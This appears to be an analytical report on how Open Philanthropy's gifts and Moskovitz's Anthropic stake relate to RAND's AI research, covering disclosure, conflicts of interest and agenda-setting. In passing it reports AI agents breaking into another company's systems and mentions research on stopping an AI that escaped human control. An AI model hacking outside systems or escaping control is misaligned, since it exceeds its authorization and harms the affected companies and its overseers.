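Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. In 2025 he transferred his shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The stated aim was to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

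He therefore owned part of an AI company while his foundation was paying for research on how to regulate such companies. At least $29.5 million of the $42 million in AI gifts to RAND dates from this period, including both gifts made before the order. Cruz thought the order protected established AI companies. If so, a large investor in Anthropic stood to gain. But the rules could also have hurt Anthropic. Alstott had asked for a system in which the government could stop a company from releasing a model, and an investor thinking only of his shares would have had little reason to pay for that. Open Philanthropy had also funded work on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed.

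After the transfer, Moskovitz no longer profits personally, but RAND's donor has a direct interest in Anthropic's success. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, wrote on X in September that Good Ventures holds the shares, that their value had grown to more than $7.7 billion and that they make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures' total assets in June 2024 were only slightly higher, at $7.9 billion. His figures need checking against the foundation's own accounts, but they are plausible given how much Anthropic's value had risen. If they are right, a fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the money available for future gifts to RAND and the foundation's other grantees.

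Bass accuses METR, RAND's partner in the Canary testing project, of being an evaluator "on Anthropic's payroll". His evidence shows at most that some of METR's funders depend on a donor who owns Anthropic stock, which is a fairly remote incentive. For RAND, the incentive is probably weaker still. No single RAND report is likely to move Anthropic's share price much, and a foundation of this size could keep funding RAND's AI center after a large loss. The foundation could also weaken the incentive by selling the shares.

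The issue may grow as more AI wealth goes to charities. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. That projected sum is about seventy times RAND's annual revenue. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of advanced AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. RAND has hundreds of millions of dollars in federal contracts, so it is better placed than a small nonprofit to refuse such money or do without it.

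### Criticism under the Trump administration

In September 2025 Fox News presented Matheny as a "doomsayer" who might become a major force against Trump's AI agenda. Its main source was the former Defense Department official who accused him of placing like-minded people in government. Because the official is anonymous, readers cannot tell whether he or she had a stake in the dispute, such as a job with an AI contractor.

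Fox also cited recent RAND social media posts as evidence that RAND was still pushing for regulation. One was about AI changing the economics of cybersecurity, and another warned about people using chatbots as therapists. Both concern harms that were already visible and that worry many people who do not fear human extinction. If anything, the examples support RAND's reply that it looks at AI broadly.

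RAND's spokesperson also said that much of its analysis concerned key parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including data center security, energy and the evaluation of AI models. Matheny appreciated that the administration "may have different views" from the previous one, the spokesperson added, and wanted to help it shape policy. Think tanks with federal contracts have to say something like this after an election. RAND has to please both its federal and its philanthropic funders, and in 2025 they wanted different things.

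Two months later, Roytburg reported, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks broadened the criticism, writing on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Sacks drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that work on catastrophic risk from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and identified Open Philanthropy as the largest by far.

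Roytburg's account of the charge does not mention RAND. Even if the $1 billion total included all of Open Philanthropy's AI and biosecurity money for RAND, that money would be less than 6% of it. Weiss-Blatt's finding that a few rich people supplied much of the field's money fits what is known about RAND's AI center. Sacks's conclusion about public opinion is harder to accept. He pointed out that 83% of people polled in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States, but the two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to be evidence of a campaign. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what these donors talk about.

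An Open Philanthropy spokesperson answered that AI had enormous potential and also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that the organization supported nonpartisan work on both. Sacks had interests of his own as a venture capitalist, and he has long argued for leaving the technology industry largely unregulated. His firm, Craft Ventures, did not immediately respond to Fortune. A financial interest does not rule out sincere belief, whether in a technology investor who thinks regulation is harmful or in a donor who owns Anthropic shares and thinks AI is dangerous.

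The Washington Examiner's April 2026 article included new documents, obtained by the paper under the Freedom of Information Act, about Matheny's time in the White House before he joined RAND. Matheny had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown center Matheny had founded, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan went on to help design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls, but the administration rescinded the rule.

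The documents are less damaging than this sequence suggests. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked in the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Anthropic's support for chip controls in 2025 is also poor evidence of why officials adopted them years earlier. Buchanan said he had broken no legal or ethical rule and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. It asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none.

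The documents show that before Matheny came to RAND, he had recruited from an institution with the same donor. He may have done so because he knew Buchanan's work, and in 2021 few people knew both AI and national security well. But through hiring like this, a donor's early choice of whom to fund can still affect policy long after the grant is spent.

By June 2026 Sacks was stepping back from daily work at the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but the attacks on effective altruism grew. In September, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), in the Examiner, reported on the funding of organizations that warn about AI. In October, Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026), in the Stanford Review, traced the backers of an open letter by AI company employees to effective altruist groups. Some of the evidence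 is financial, but some is slight, such as an account on an effective altruism forum.

This method can easily link almost anyone. The article lists Representative Jay Obernolte among lawmakers with ties to Anthropic because the company is the top contributor to his campaign committee for 2025–26. But Obernolte was also one of the six who signed the 2023 letter to NIST complaining about the quality of AI safety research.

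Some of these later attacks came from officials RAND could not ignore, though RAND was not the main subject of any of them. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked the movement for "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". The Pentagon sponsors three of RAND's four federal research centers and decides whether to renew them. A RAND researcher deciding how strongly to word a warning about AI in 2026 therefore had reason to worry about offending the Pentagon as well as disappointing a donor, and the Pentagon's money was worth far more to RAND.

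## What RAND discloses about who paid for its AI studies

Judging whether a donor influenced a RAND study requires knowing who paid for it. RAND publishes a good deal about its donors in general, but connecting a particular donor to a particular AI report is much harder because each public record omits information that the others don't supply.

| Public record | Donors named | Sums | Link to a particular study |
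|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's list of funders | Those giving at least $100,000 in a year | Totals by category | None |
| RAND's list of gift-supported research | None | None | Shows only that gifts supported the study |
| Funding statements in three AI reports | None | None | Yes |
| Audited accounts | None | Totals by purpose | None |
| Public tax return | Not required | Totals by type of revenue | None |
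| Open Philanthropy's published grants | Open Philanthropy | Each gift | A named report in 2014; programs, projects or centers for the AI gifts |

### The list of funders

RAND's AI center refers readers to *How We're Funded*, a page that covers all of RAND. The October 2026 version reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, but doesn't separate the center's supporters from those who funded research on schools or veterans.

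The page gives the most detail on government funding. It lists individual Pentagon offices, such as the Office of Net Assessment, and gives separate revenue totals for the Army and the Air Force. It gives only one total for all foundations and another for all other contributions. The contributions total is far below the figure in RAND's audited accounts. This may be because the page excludes "RAND-initiated research", which may be how RAND classes much of the AI center's work.

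RAND's page lists Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)", so readers who know only the old name could miss it. The trust manages donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and then recommends where it should go. The page doesn't list Good Ventures, although Good Ventures recorded an award to RAND during the year in question. Perhaps that payment went through the trust, or RAND credited it to another year.

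RAND lists the Coefficient Giving entry under "unrestricted gifts". The trust appears again under "directed gifts", without mention of who recommended the money. Open Philanthropy's award for Canary was tied to that project, so it would belong under "directed gifts". The unexplained entry could therefore be Canary money or a gift from someone with no interest in AI. RAND also lists Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds too, but doesn't identify the people behind those gifts.

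RAND also has a donor roll for its Tomorrow Demands Today campaign. The roll groups supporters by the total they gave, so it does not show what anyone gave in a particular year. RAND's list of research supported by gifts has 694 entries, including *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*. The list shows that donors helped pay for that paper, but not which donors.

### Funding statements in the reports

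Three reports on AI security show how RAND describes gift-funded work to readers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, covers how companies can stop thieves from copying a model's trained parameters. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends that work to the techniques and know-how behind the models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for running AI models in data centers with few outside connections. It uses the AI center's current name, so it probably dates from October 2025 or later.

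| Report | RAND center | Stated source of the money | Stated origin of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Securing AI Model Weights* | Meselson Center | "gifts from RAND supporters" | None in the funding statement |
| *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* | CAST | "income from operations and gifts and grants from philanthropic supporters" | "independently initiated" |
| *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* | CAST | Same wording | Same wording |

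Three reports are too few to show how often RAND's AI studies omit their donors' names. But the two from CAST describe their funding in almost identical sentences, which suggests the wording is standard.

The newer wording gives more information about who chose the topic but is vaguer than the 2024 statement about who paid, because it adds RAND's own operating income as a source without giving proportions. Gifts might have covered nearly all of the cost or very little of it. The 2026 report also states that clients, donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". RAND made a more general promise in the 2024 report, in a paragraph on research integrity, to disclose "the source of funding of published research". Giving the source as "gifts from RAND supporters" fulfills that promise only loosely.

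The 2024 report came from the Meselson Center, which worked on both biological threats and emerging technology. Open Philanthropy had made gifts to RAND for AI and for biosecurity, so even a reader who guessed the donor correctly couldn't tell which kind of gift had paid for the report.

In its reports for government clients, RAND ordinarily names the office that commissioned the work. Readers of an Army study can therefore see that the Army had a stake in the answer and discount the findings accordingly.

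Private grants can be just as easy to trace. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* connects the 2014 marijuana grant to one report and links to it. The write-up cites RAND's grant proposal as a source and provides notes from a conversation with the lead researcher after publication. RAND's staff reviewed the write-up before it appeared. The public record of this $103,000 grant is much clearer than that of the $6 million that went to the AI center a decade later.

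### Tracing the money behind one report

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* on July 20, 2026. According to its funding statement, the center initiated the research itself, using operating income and philanthropic money. A reader who wants to know whether Open Philanthropy paid for the paper is referred to the center's website for "a complete list of donors and funders".

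The funding page there lists donors to RAND as a whole and leaves out those who gave less than $100,000. It covers the year to September 2025, so it also leaves out anyone who first gave in the almost ten months between then and the report's release. The aide finds the entry for Coefficient Giving and, after looking up the name, learns that this is Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's grant records include the $6 million gift of August 2024 for TASP, which later became part of CAST. The gift is the best available clue to who paid for the report because it connects the donor with the center that produced it. But it came nearly two years before the report, and the center could have spent the money on other studies by then.

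The tax filings add little. Grantable's compilation shows large payments from Good Ventures to RAND, but Good Ventures described them only as general support. RAND's latest tax return and accounts both cover the year before the report appeared. The accounts for the year it appeared will probably come out in spring 2027, if RAND keeps to its usual schedule. If they follow the same format, they will sort gifts by purpose without naming donors.

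The aide can reasonably conclude that Open Philanthropy probably helped pay for the report, because it made the largest publicly known gift to the center. But the public records can't show whether its money paid for most of the work, a few weeks of one author's time, or nothing.

RAND could probably find out who paid, because it allocates staff costs by time spent and has to track restricted gifts until it has used them as the donors specified. The report gives an email address for the center, so the aide could ask, though RAND would not have to answer.

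### Conflicts of interest, peer review and drafts

All RAND employees must take training on conflicts of interest and report their outside interests, according to RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026). Its more detailed rules apply to research for federal health agencies, where researchers must disclose, among other things, holdings of more than $5,000 in a company related to their responsibilities, including those of a spouse or anyone else in the household.

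Administrators check the disclosures against the companies that the research might affect. They check before RAND submits a proposal, before it spends the money, whenever a researcher joins, and every quarter during the project. RAND's lawyers then decide whether a conflict exists. The remedies range from disclosing the conflict publicly to selling the shares or taking the researcher off part of the work. If RAND finds that someone broke the rules, it has 120 days to review whether the research was biased.

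The health rules don't count a researcher's RAND salary as a financial interest, so a researcher whose job depends on gifts from one foundation doesn't have to declare that dependence. The AI center is covered by RAND's general policy, which may differ in its details but probably treats salaries the same way.

RAND has a stricter rule about weapons makers. It accepts no project sponsorship or gifts from companies, or divisions of companies, whose main business is supplying the Defense Department. The Quincy Institute, a Washington group that favors a less military foreign policy, described the rule in *Big Ideas and Big Money*, its study of think tank funding, and called RAND's conflict-of-interest policy "robust".

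RAND's research standards and integrity statement contain no similar rule for AI companies. RAND lists Microsoft (Netherlands) among its private-sector clients but does not describe the work, which may have had nothing to do with AI. Companies supplied $2.9 million in fiscal 2025, less than 1% of the revenue on RAND's funding page. A ban on gifts from AI companies would not apply to Good Ventures, which is a foundation, even if it owns Anthropic shares.

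AI companies have given RAND information, which has been more useful to it than their money. *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies. The study could hardly have been done without such interviews, because few outsiders know how these companies protect their models. RAND was fairly open about whom it interviewed. The report breaks down the interviewees by type of employer and names those who agreed to be named, so readers can judge how far the industry's view might have affected the recommendations.

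RAND also names its peer reviewers, though many academic journals keep theirs anonymous. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security and Michael Vermeer of RAND reviewed the 2024 report, and Vermeer and Michael Sulmeyer reviewed the 2026 report. Readers can check whether the reviewers had ties to a donor or a company.

RAND is less clear about who else sees a draft. Its standards and integrity statement don't mention whether a donor may read one before publication, or what happens if the donor objects. The 2024 report thanks eleven people for help with "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking". One of them is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and was formerly one of its two chief executives.

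The acknowledgment doesn't specify how Karnofsky helped. He had worked on AI risk for years, so the authors had good reason to consult him regardless of who funded the report. Nothing suggests that he asked for a change on a donor's behalf. But he had helped found the organization that was very likely RAND's largest donor that year. The funding statement in the same report mentions only "RAND supporters", so a reader who didn't recognize his name would have no reason to suspect a connection.

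A donor can comment on a draft without changing its conclusions. The Quincy Institute describes how the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, let the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates comment on a draft about American policy toward Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes and kept her main argument. The public learned of this only from leaked emails. RAND could easily publish its rule on donors' access to drafts, if it has one.

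### Outside ratings

The Quincy Institute scores think tanks on a five-star scale. A think tank earns one star for publishing a list of donors, one if the list has no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more, and one for updating it every year. It earns two more stars for giving the exact amount of each donation, or one more for sorting donors into at least four ranges by amount.

By these criteria, RAND's current list of funders would earn two or three stars. The list is public, and RAND appears to update it yearly, but it gives neither exact amounts nor ranges. The star for having no anonymous donors is debatable. RAND labels no donor anonymous, but it omits those who gave less than $100,000 and doesn't name the people behind several donor-advised funds. A generous rater might add a star for the campaign roll, which sorts donors by amount.

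This estimate fits the published results reasonably well. The Quincy Institute studied 50 leading think tanks and listed nine with four or five stars, though it gave the number as ten in one place. RAND is not one of the nine. The Quincy Institute gave itself four stars.

RAND is still more open than many of its peers. In the original study, 18 of the 50 think tanks disclosed almost nothing about their donors. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that an expanded version covers 75 think tanks, about 40% of which name no donors. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) cites a separate international survey in which 35% of responding think tanks in North America disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia.

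The Quincy Institute's data are of little use for tracing gifts for AI research, however, because its tracker leaves out foundations. It covers only money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors, since including every kind of donor would have taken too much work. The institute also proposes a law requiring nonprofits that try to influence policy to disclose government and corporate donors who give more than $10,000. As described, that law would not cover Open Philanthropy's gifts.

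An older standard, Transparify's, comes closer to what the aide needed. *What do we rate?* explains that Transparify's raters look for who funds a think tank, with how much, and "to do what work". Two raters examine each website separately, and a third person settles any disagreement, according to Transparify's *What is think tank transparency?*. Transparify gives two stars to a think tank that lists many or all of its donors with little or no financial information, as RAND's list does. It last updated its ratings in 2018, before any of the AI gifts.

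Congress asks for less disclosure than either group does. House committees require witnesses to fill out a form about possible conflicts of interest, though many witnesses ignore it, and the Senate has no such form. So when Alstott recommended rules for AI developers to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, he didn't have to mention that Open Philanthropy had made a gift to RAND five months earlier.

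### Naming donors or pooling their gifts

RAND explains why it seeks gifts, but neither its funding page nor its FAQ explains why the AI reports leave donors unnamed.

RAND could give respectable reasons for not naming the donors behind each study. If Matheny combines several donors' gifts in one research fund and the center adds some operating income, no single donor has paid for any particular study, and crediting only one of them would be misleading. Naming a foundation in a report might also give the foundation more of a stake in what the report concludes. And researchers who don't know whose gift is paying for their time can't easily tailor their findings to please that donor.

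That last reason is weak for CAST, whose staff almost certainly know about Open Philanthropy's support. RAND can't be protecting the donor's privacy either, because Open Philanthropy publicly discloses its gifts.

RAND's own research standards favor more detail. Under them, teams should report their "sources of support" clearly and "to the greatest extent feasible", so that people who use or evaluate the research have what they need. Most readers of a report will never consult the list of funders, and those who do can't tell from it which donors support AI research.

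Naming donors would also help outsiders test whether gifts affect findings. The Quincy Institute cites work by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas on 45 think tanks that study nuclear weapons. All 45 acknowledged money from nuclear contractors or from governments with an interest in keeping the weapons deployed. Egeland and Pelopidas then interviewed staff and grant managers, and found evidence that funding sometimes led to self-censorship. They knew who had a financial stake because the think tanks had disclosed it. A researcher could not compare RAND's AI reports by donor, because RAND doesn't name the donors behind them.

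On balance, the case for naming large donors is stronger, and RAND could do so while still pooling gifts. Each report could name any donor that supplied, for example, at least a tenth of the center's gift income in the previous year, and give that donor's share. The aide would then know how heavily the center depended on Coefficient Giving when it produced the report, even though nobody could trace the foundation's money to a particular chapter.

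## Whether the gifts changed what RAND studied, 2022 to 2026

Well before Open Philanthropy funded its AI work, RAND was studying AI, mostly as a tool for the military and other agencies. After 2022 it built a large program on frontier AI. Many of the new subjects match policy ideas that Luke Muehlhauser published in the month of the first gift. Muehlhauser recommended half of Open Philanthropy's AI money for RAND.

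A match like this doesn't show that the gifts influenced RAND's agenda. They did if, without them, RAND would have studied other things, or less of the same thing. A donor can have this effect by asking for particular studies or by paying for more of what RAND's president already wanted to do. Critics of RAND tend to suspect the first, which would leave clearer evidence, such as a project RAND began at the donor's request or a subject it dropped because the donor disliked it.

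### RAND's AI work before and after 2022

The government was buying AI research from RAND years before ChatGPT. According to RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Congress, in its defense authorization act for 2019, and the Pentagon's AI center both wanted to know whether the military was ready to use AI. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, by Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, examined one military use. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2020) compared 60 years of publications from the two countries. RAND researchers also wrote essays for a national commission on AI and security, and in 2018 Edward Geist co-wrote a RAND paper on AI and nuclear war.

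It is hard to measure how much the work grew after that. *RAND AI Technology Analysis*, an unofficial study, searched RAND documents for mentions of AI technologies.

| Year | RAND documents | Documents with AI technologies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 385 | 48 | 12.5% |
| 2021 | 465 | 89 | 19.1% |
| 2022 | 386 | 65 | 16.8% |
| 2023 | 460 | 72 | 15.7% |
| 2024 | 399 | 90 | 22.6% |
| 2025, to June | 135 | 39 | 28.9% |

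The share fell slightly in 2023, when Open Philanthropy made its first two AI gifts, and then rose quickly. Research takes time to publish, so if the gifts had an effect, one would expect it to appear after a year. But the number of AI documents in 2024 was almost the same as in 2021, before Matheny arrived.

These figures are a poor measure of frontier AI research. They include studies that used machine learning only to analyze data, and the researcher with the most AI documents worked on health care. Matheny told Schneider, in *RAND's Matheny on AI X-Risk and Bureaucracy*, that RAND was training all its staff to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Mentions of AI would therefore have risen even if nobody had changed subject. The study found only 18 documents involving such models in five and a half years. It also left out about 14% of the documents it started with,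 according to *RAND Corporation 2020+ Enhanced Modern Era Analysis* (2025), which describes the data.

RAND's own pages give a better idea of the growth, though not year by year. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page, which covers the whole subject, listed 772 items in August 2026. *Research and Commentary* lists 75 from one newer center, which studies the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks.

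At RAND's average cost per employee, Open Philanthropy's $42 million for AI would fund roughly 140 people for a year, although part of it went to students, trainees and research on China. An ordinary shift in interests among existing staff would not have added that much capacity.

RAND describes these main lines of work at its AI center, CAST:

- **AI security:** Researchers study how to protect frontier models from theft, and what such models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defense.
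- **AI and biology:** They test whether AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, partly through the Canary project with METR.
- **Computing power:** They estimate how much of it frontier AI needs, and how governments could use control over it as a policy tool.
- **Energy:** They study how much electricity AI will need and what that demand implies.
- **Governance:** They develop and criticize legal and policy options for new technologies.
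- **Biological resilience:** They look for ways to detect and contain outbreaks and to protect essential workers and infrastructure.
- **Mirror life:** They examine how to avoid the creation of organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which might endanger people, animals and plants.
- **AI analysts:** They are building AI systems to do some of the center's own research.

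This is very different from measuring the Pentagon's readiness for AI, but the older military interest continues. In August 2026 CAST featured a war game on AI in a future conflict between the United States and China, and in September it featured a paper on American strategy for superintelligence, according to RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*.

### Muehlhauser's list

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that he generally thought the United States regulated too much. He made an exception for AI because half the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He chose policies that he guessed would reduce that risk.

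The list is the best public guide to what Muehlhauser, the officer behind the gifts, wanted from government, but he attached many caveats to it. The opinions were his own, not those of Open Philanthropy or of Anthropic, on whose board he sat without pay or shares. None of the ideas was original to him, none had received enough scrutiny, and some might do harm. He also did not present them as a research program for RAND.

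RAND's work on most of the ideas is described above, including the recommendations in Jeff Alstott's 2023 testimony. RAND researchers also wrote in 2024 about security features in chips and legal liability for AI harms. In 2025 Lennart Heim, then at RAND, analyzed a Biden administration export rule that covered some AI models, and Michael Vermeer examined last-resort ways to stop an AI that had escaped human control. A 2026 RAND study weighed the costs and benefits of a $10 billion national investment in AI safety and security research, according to RAND's publication list for Pauline Moore, who co-wrote it.

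| Muehlhauser's idea | Related RAND work | Did RAND take it up? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control exports of frontier AI models | Heim's analysis of the export rule | In part |
| 2. Require security features on advanced chips | The 2024 work on chips | Yes |
| 3. Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Alstott proposed that owners report clusters, but not that they need a license | In part |
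| 4. Require a license to develop frontier models | Alstott proposed assessments that could stop a model's release | In part |
| 5. Require strict information security | Reports on protecting model weights, algorithms and data centers | Yes |
| 6. Require safety tests, some by independent auditors | Canary and earlier model evaluations; Alstott's proposal for independent assessment | Yes |
| 7. Fund research on making AI safe and understanding how it works | The study of a $10 billion investment | Yes |
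| 8. Fund research on defensive information security | Design work on secure data centers, more than on how to fund such research | In part |
| 9. Let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law | Alstott proposed a "safe harbor" for sharing safety problems | In part |
| 10. Require reports of AI incidents | The same safe harbor, which would have encouraged reports | In part |
| 11. Clarify developers' liability for harm | The 2024 work on liability | Yes |
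| 12. Create ways to shut down large clusters quickly | Vermeer's paper, which concerned much more extreme measures | Barely |

RAND clearly took up five of the twelve ideas, took up six in part, and came close to the last one. That is a lot of overlap, even though several of the partial matches rest on a single Senate testimony and studying an idea doesn't mean endorsing it.

The overlap is weaker evidence of the donor's influence because the ideas were not unusual. Muehlhauser said that experts were already working out the details of most of them. Those experts could have included people at RAND, in which case some of the influence went from researchers to the donor. The economics blog Marginal Revolution also reposted his list the same month, so anyone could have learned his views without private contact with him.

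RAND also studied many topics outside the twelve ideas. Some appear in a footnote where Muehlhauser explained what he had deliberately left out.

| Subject RAND studied | Muehlhauser's view in April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Left out deliberately. He saw advantages and drawbacks, but thought some of his ideas might depend on them |
| Movement of skilled AI workers between countries | Unsure. Immigration moves talent without creating it, but might still speed up AI |
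| Electricity for AI data centers | Not mentioned, but he doubted the value of subsidies that could speed up AI |
| China and the geopolitics of AGI | No idea specifically about either |
| Biological tools, pandemics and mirror life | Not mentioned, but Open Philanthropy has a separate biosecurity program |
| AI in schools and its effects on jobs | Not mentioned |

RAND's biology research is weak evidence, because the same donor paid for it under another heading. Its work on electricity is better evidence. Muehlhauser had come to think, with low confidence, that subsidizing American chip factories and AI research would do more harm than good, because it would probably bring powerful AI sooner. Yet in the fall of 2025 RAND's AI center promoted a RAND report on how to add enough power by 2030 to meet the growing demand from AI. If the center took its subjects from Muehlhauser, it would have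 had little reason to help data centers expand.

His view may have changed by then, and someone with his fears could prefer the data centers to be in the United States, where American rules apply. But the example suggests that the center could work on subjects its main known donor had reason to dislike.

### Four explanations

If the donor steered RAND, RAND's subjects should have moved toward the donor's after April 2023, and the timing fits. Sella Nevo, CAST's director, said in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that RAND began its AI evaluations around mid-2023. By December 2023, RAND had a report on protecting model weights, the fifth subject on Muehlhauser's list.

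But Matheny and Alstott were two of that report's five authors, as VentureBeat noted, so Matheny, RAND's president, evidently cared enough about the subject to work on it himself. Canary, the only project specified in advance in Open Philanthropy's listed AI awards, is also weak evidence that the donor steered RAND's research, because RAND and METR had obtained money for it from The Audacious Project eleven months earlier. Open Philanthropy is not publicly known to have requested a particular study, but it might have done so privately, or had no need to if RAND's researchers already knew what it liked.

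Another possibility is that the donor chose to back a leader who already shared its priorities. If so, RAND would have begun to change before the money came, and it did. Matheny named technological disaster as a priority in his first summer at RAND. According to Schreckinger, some former Biden administration officials who later advised on the executive order had joined RAND in 2022. In March 2023, the month before the first gift, Matheny testified to the Senate about the risks of AI to national security. The donor cited his earlier career when it explained the gift.

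Matheny's approach to recruiting also mattered, because recruiting can change a research program even when no donor asks for a change. He told Schneider that "personnel is policy", and that interviewers for some jobs on long-term issues asked candidates about compassion toward future generations. The question may have favored candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's views. RAND's technology fellowship also appeared on an effective altruism opportunities board, under global catastrophic risks (*Technology and Security Policy Fellows*).

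RAND may instead have followed government demand, which rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If so, RAND's federally sponsored centers should have done more AI work, and they did a good deal of it. In 2024 RAND studied public attitudes toward government use of AI for the Department of Homeland Security, and dozens of its experts wrote a guide to strengthening the government's AI workforce, according to RAND's *Looking Back on the Big Policy Stories of 2024* (2024). In the unofficial count, AI technologies appeared in 25% of the documents from Project AIR FORCE and 23% of those from the Homeland Security center. Both centers are federally sponsored, and their rates were the highest among the six units listed.

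Government demand is a weaker explanation for CAST, because much of the center's research had no client. Officials wanted advice on frontier AI, and Congress invited RAND's experts to testify, which must have made the subject more attractive. But a contract to study public attitudes doesn't explain RAND's research on how to keep foreign spies from stealing a company's model.

RAND says in its account of its funding that gifts pay for questions "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. The work on model weights is a good example. The problem cut across the duties of several agencies, and the AI companies that stood to benefit would have been awkward clients for a study of their own failings. If RAND's explanation is right, agencies should start paying for such research once they see the need for it. That had not clearly happened by July 2026, when CAST still described new work on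 AI security as independently initiated and partly gift-funded.

The lack of a client helps explain why RAND needed gifts, but not why it spent them on these subjects. Many other questions about AI were also new and had no client in 2023, such as how daily conversations with chatbots would affect teenagers, so someone had to decide to put the theft of model weights ahead of them.

Selection best explains the direction of RAND's work. The people, and at least some of the priorities, were in place before the first gift, and Matheny later spent AI money on subjects outside Muehlhauser's list. The gifts mainly explain its scale. Without them, Matheny would probably have built a smaller program with money from contracts, RAND's reserves and other donors. Some of those donors would have had similar concerns, since RAND also thanks Jaan Tallinn, Longview, Founders Pledge and Effektiv Spenden for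 supporting the division that contains CAST. Longview and Effektiv Spenden have ties to effective altruism, so the movement's influence on RAND's agenda may be larger than Open Philanthropy's alone.

This is still influence over RAND's agenda. Open Philanthropy could predict fairly well what Matheny would do with the money, so it didn't need to tell him what to study. It renewed its support after seeing what he had done.

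### Present harms and the cost of dissent

In his interview with Schreckinger, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon extended his concern beyond RAND to think tanks in general. He argued that when a lot of money favors research on AI as a threat to human existence, think tanks all end up naming that threat as the main problem, which he called an "echo chamber". He thought policy experts who worried that this focus excluded many other problems with AI were reluctant to object publicly.

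Bordelon also relayed a more cynical theory, that people at the top AI companies promoted fears about the end of civilization to distract officials from rules on privacy, bias and copyright that could soon cost those companies money. He did not fully endorse it, and said even critics thought most of the believers were sincere. He thought the most neglected people were researchers who expect AI to develop in fits and starts, like earlier technologies. Neither effective altruists nor investors who want faster development had much reason to fund them.

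Part of his argument is now less convincing. In December 2023 he said there was not enough evidence for some of the fears about frontier AI. In July 2026 Nevo mentioned a frontier model that had hacked an outside company that week. The rest of his argument applies even if the danger is real, because a researcher who spends a year on pathogens can't spend that year on biased hiring software.

RAND published work on present harms while the gifts arrived. Pauline Moore's list includes a 2025 study of deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) and bullying in schools. Pokhriyal, Najera and colleagues wrote about equity and AI standards for TASP, the center that received Open Philanthropy's $6 million gift. Another RAND group studies the benefits and problems of AI's spread through society, according to RAND's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands*.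 RAND's public summary of its AI research, reproduced in beSpacific's *The Rise of AI*, mentions lost jobs and algorithms that worsen inequity. Privacy is harder to find among these titles than bias or jobs.

RAND also posted *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which examined how AI companies could get regulators to put private interests ahead of public ones, a problem that worries many of RAND's critics. Edward Geist has published a paper called *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, according to RAND's *Edward Geist*, so a RAND researcher could openly question how powerful AI might become. These examples are evidence against a blanket ban on dissent, but they don't show whether cautious researchers decided not to write other papers.

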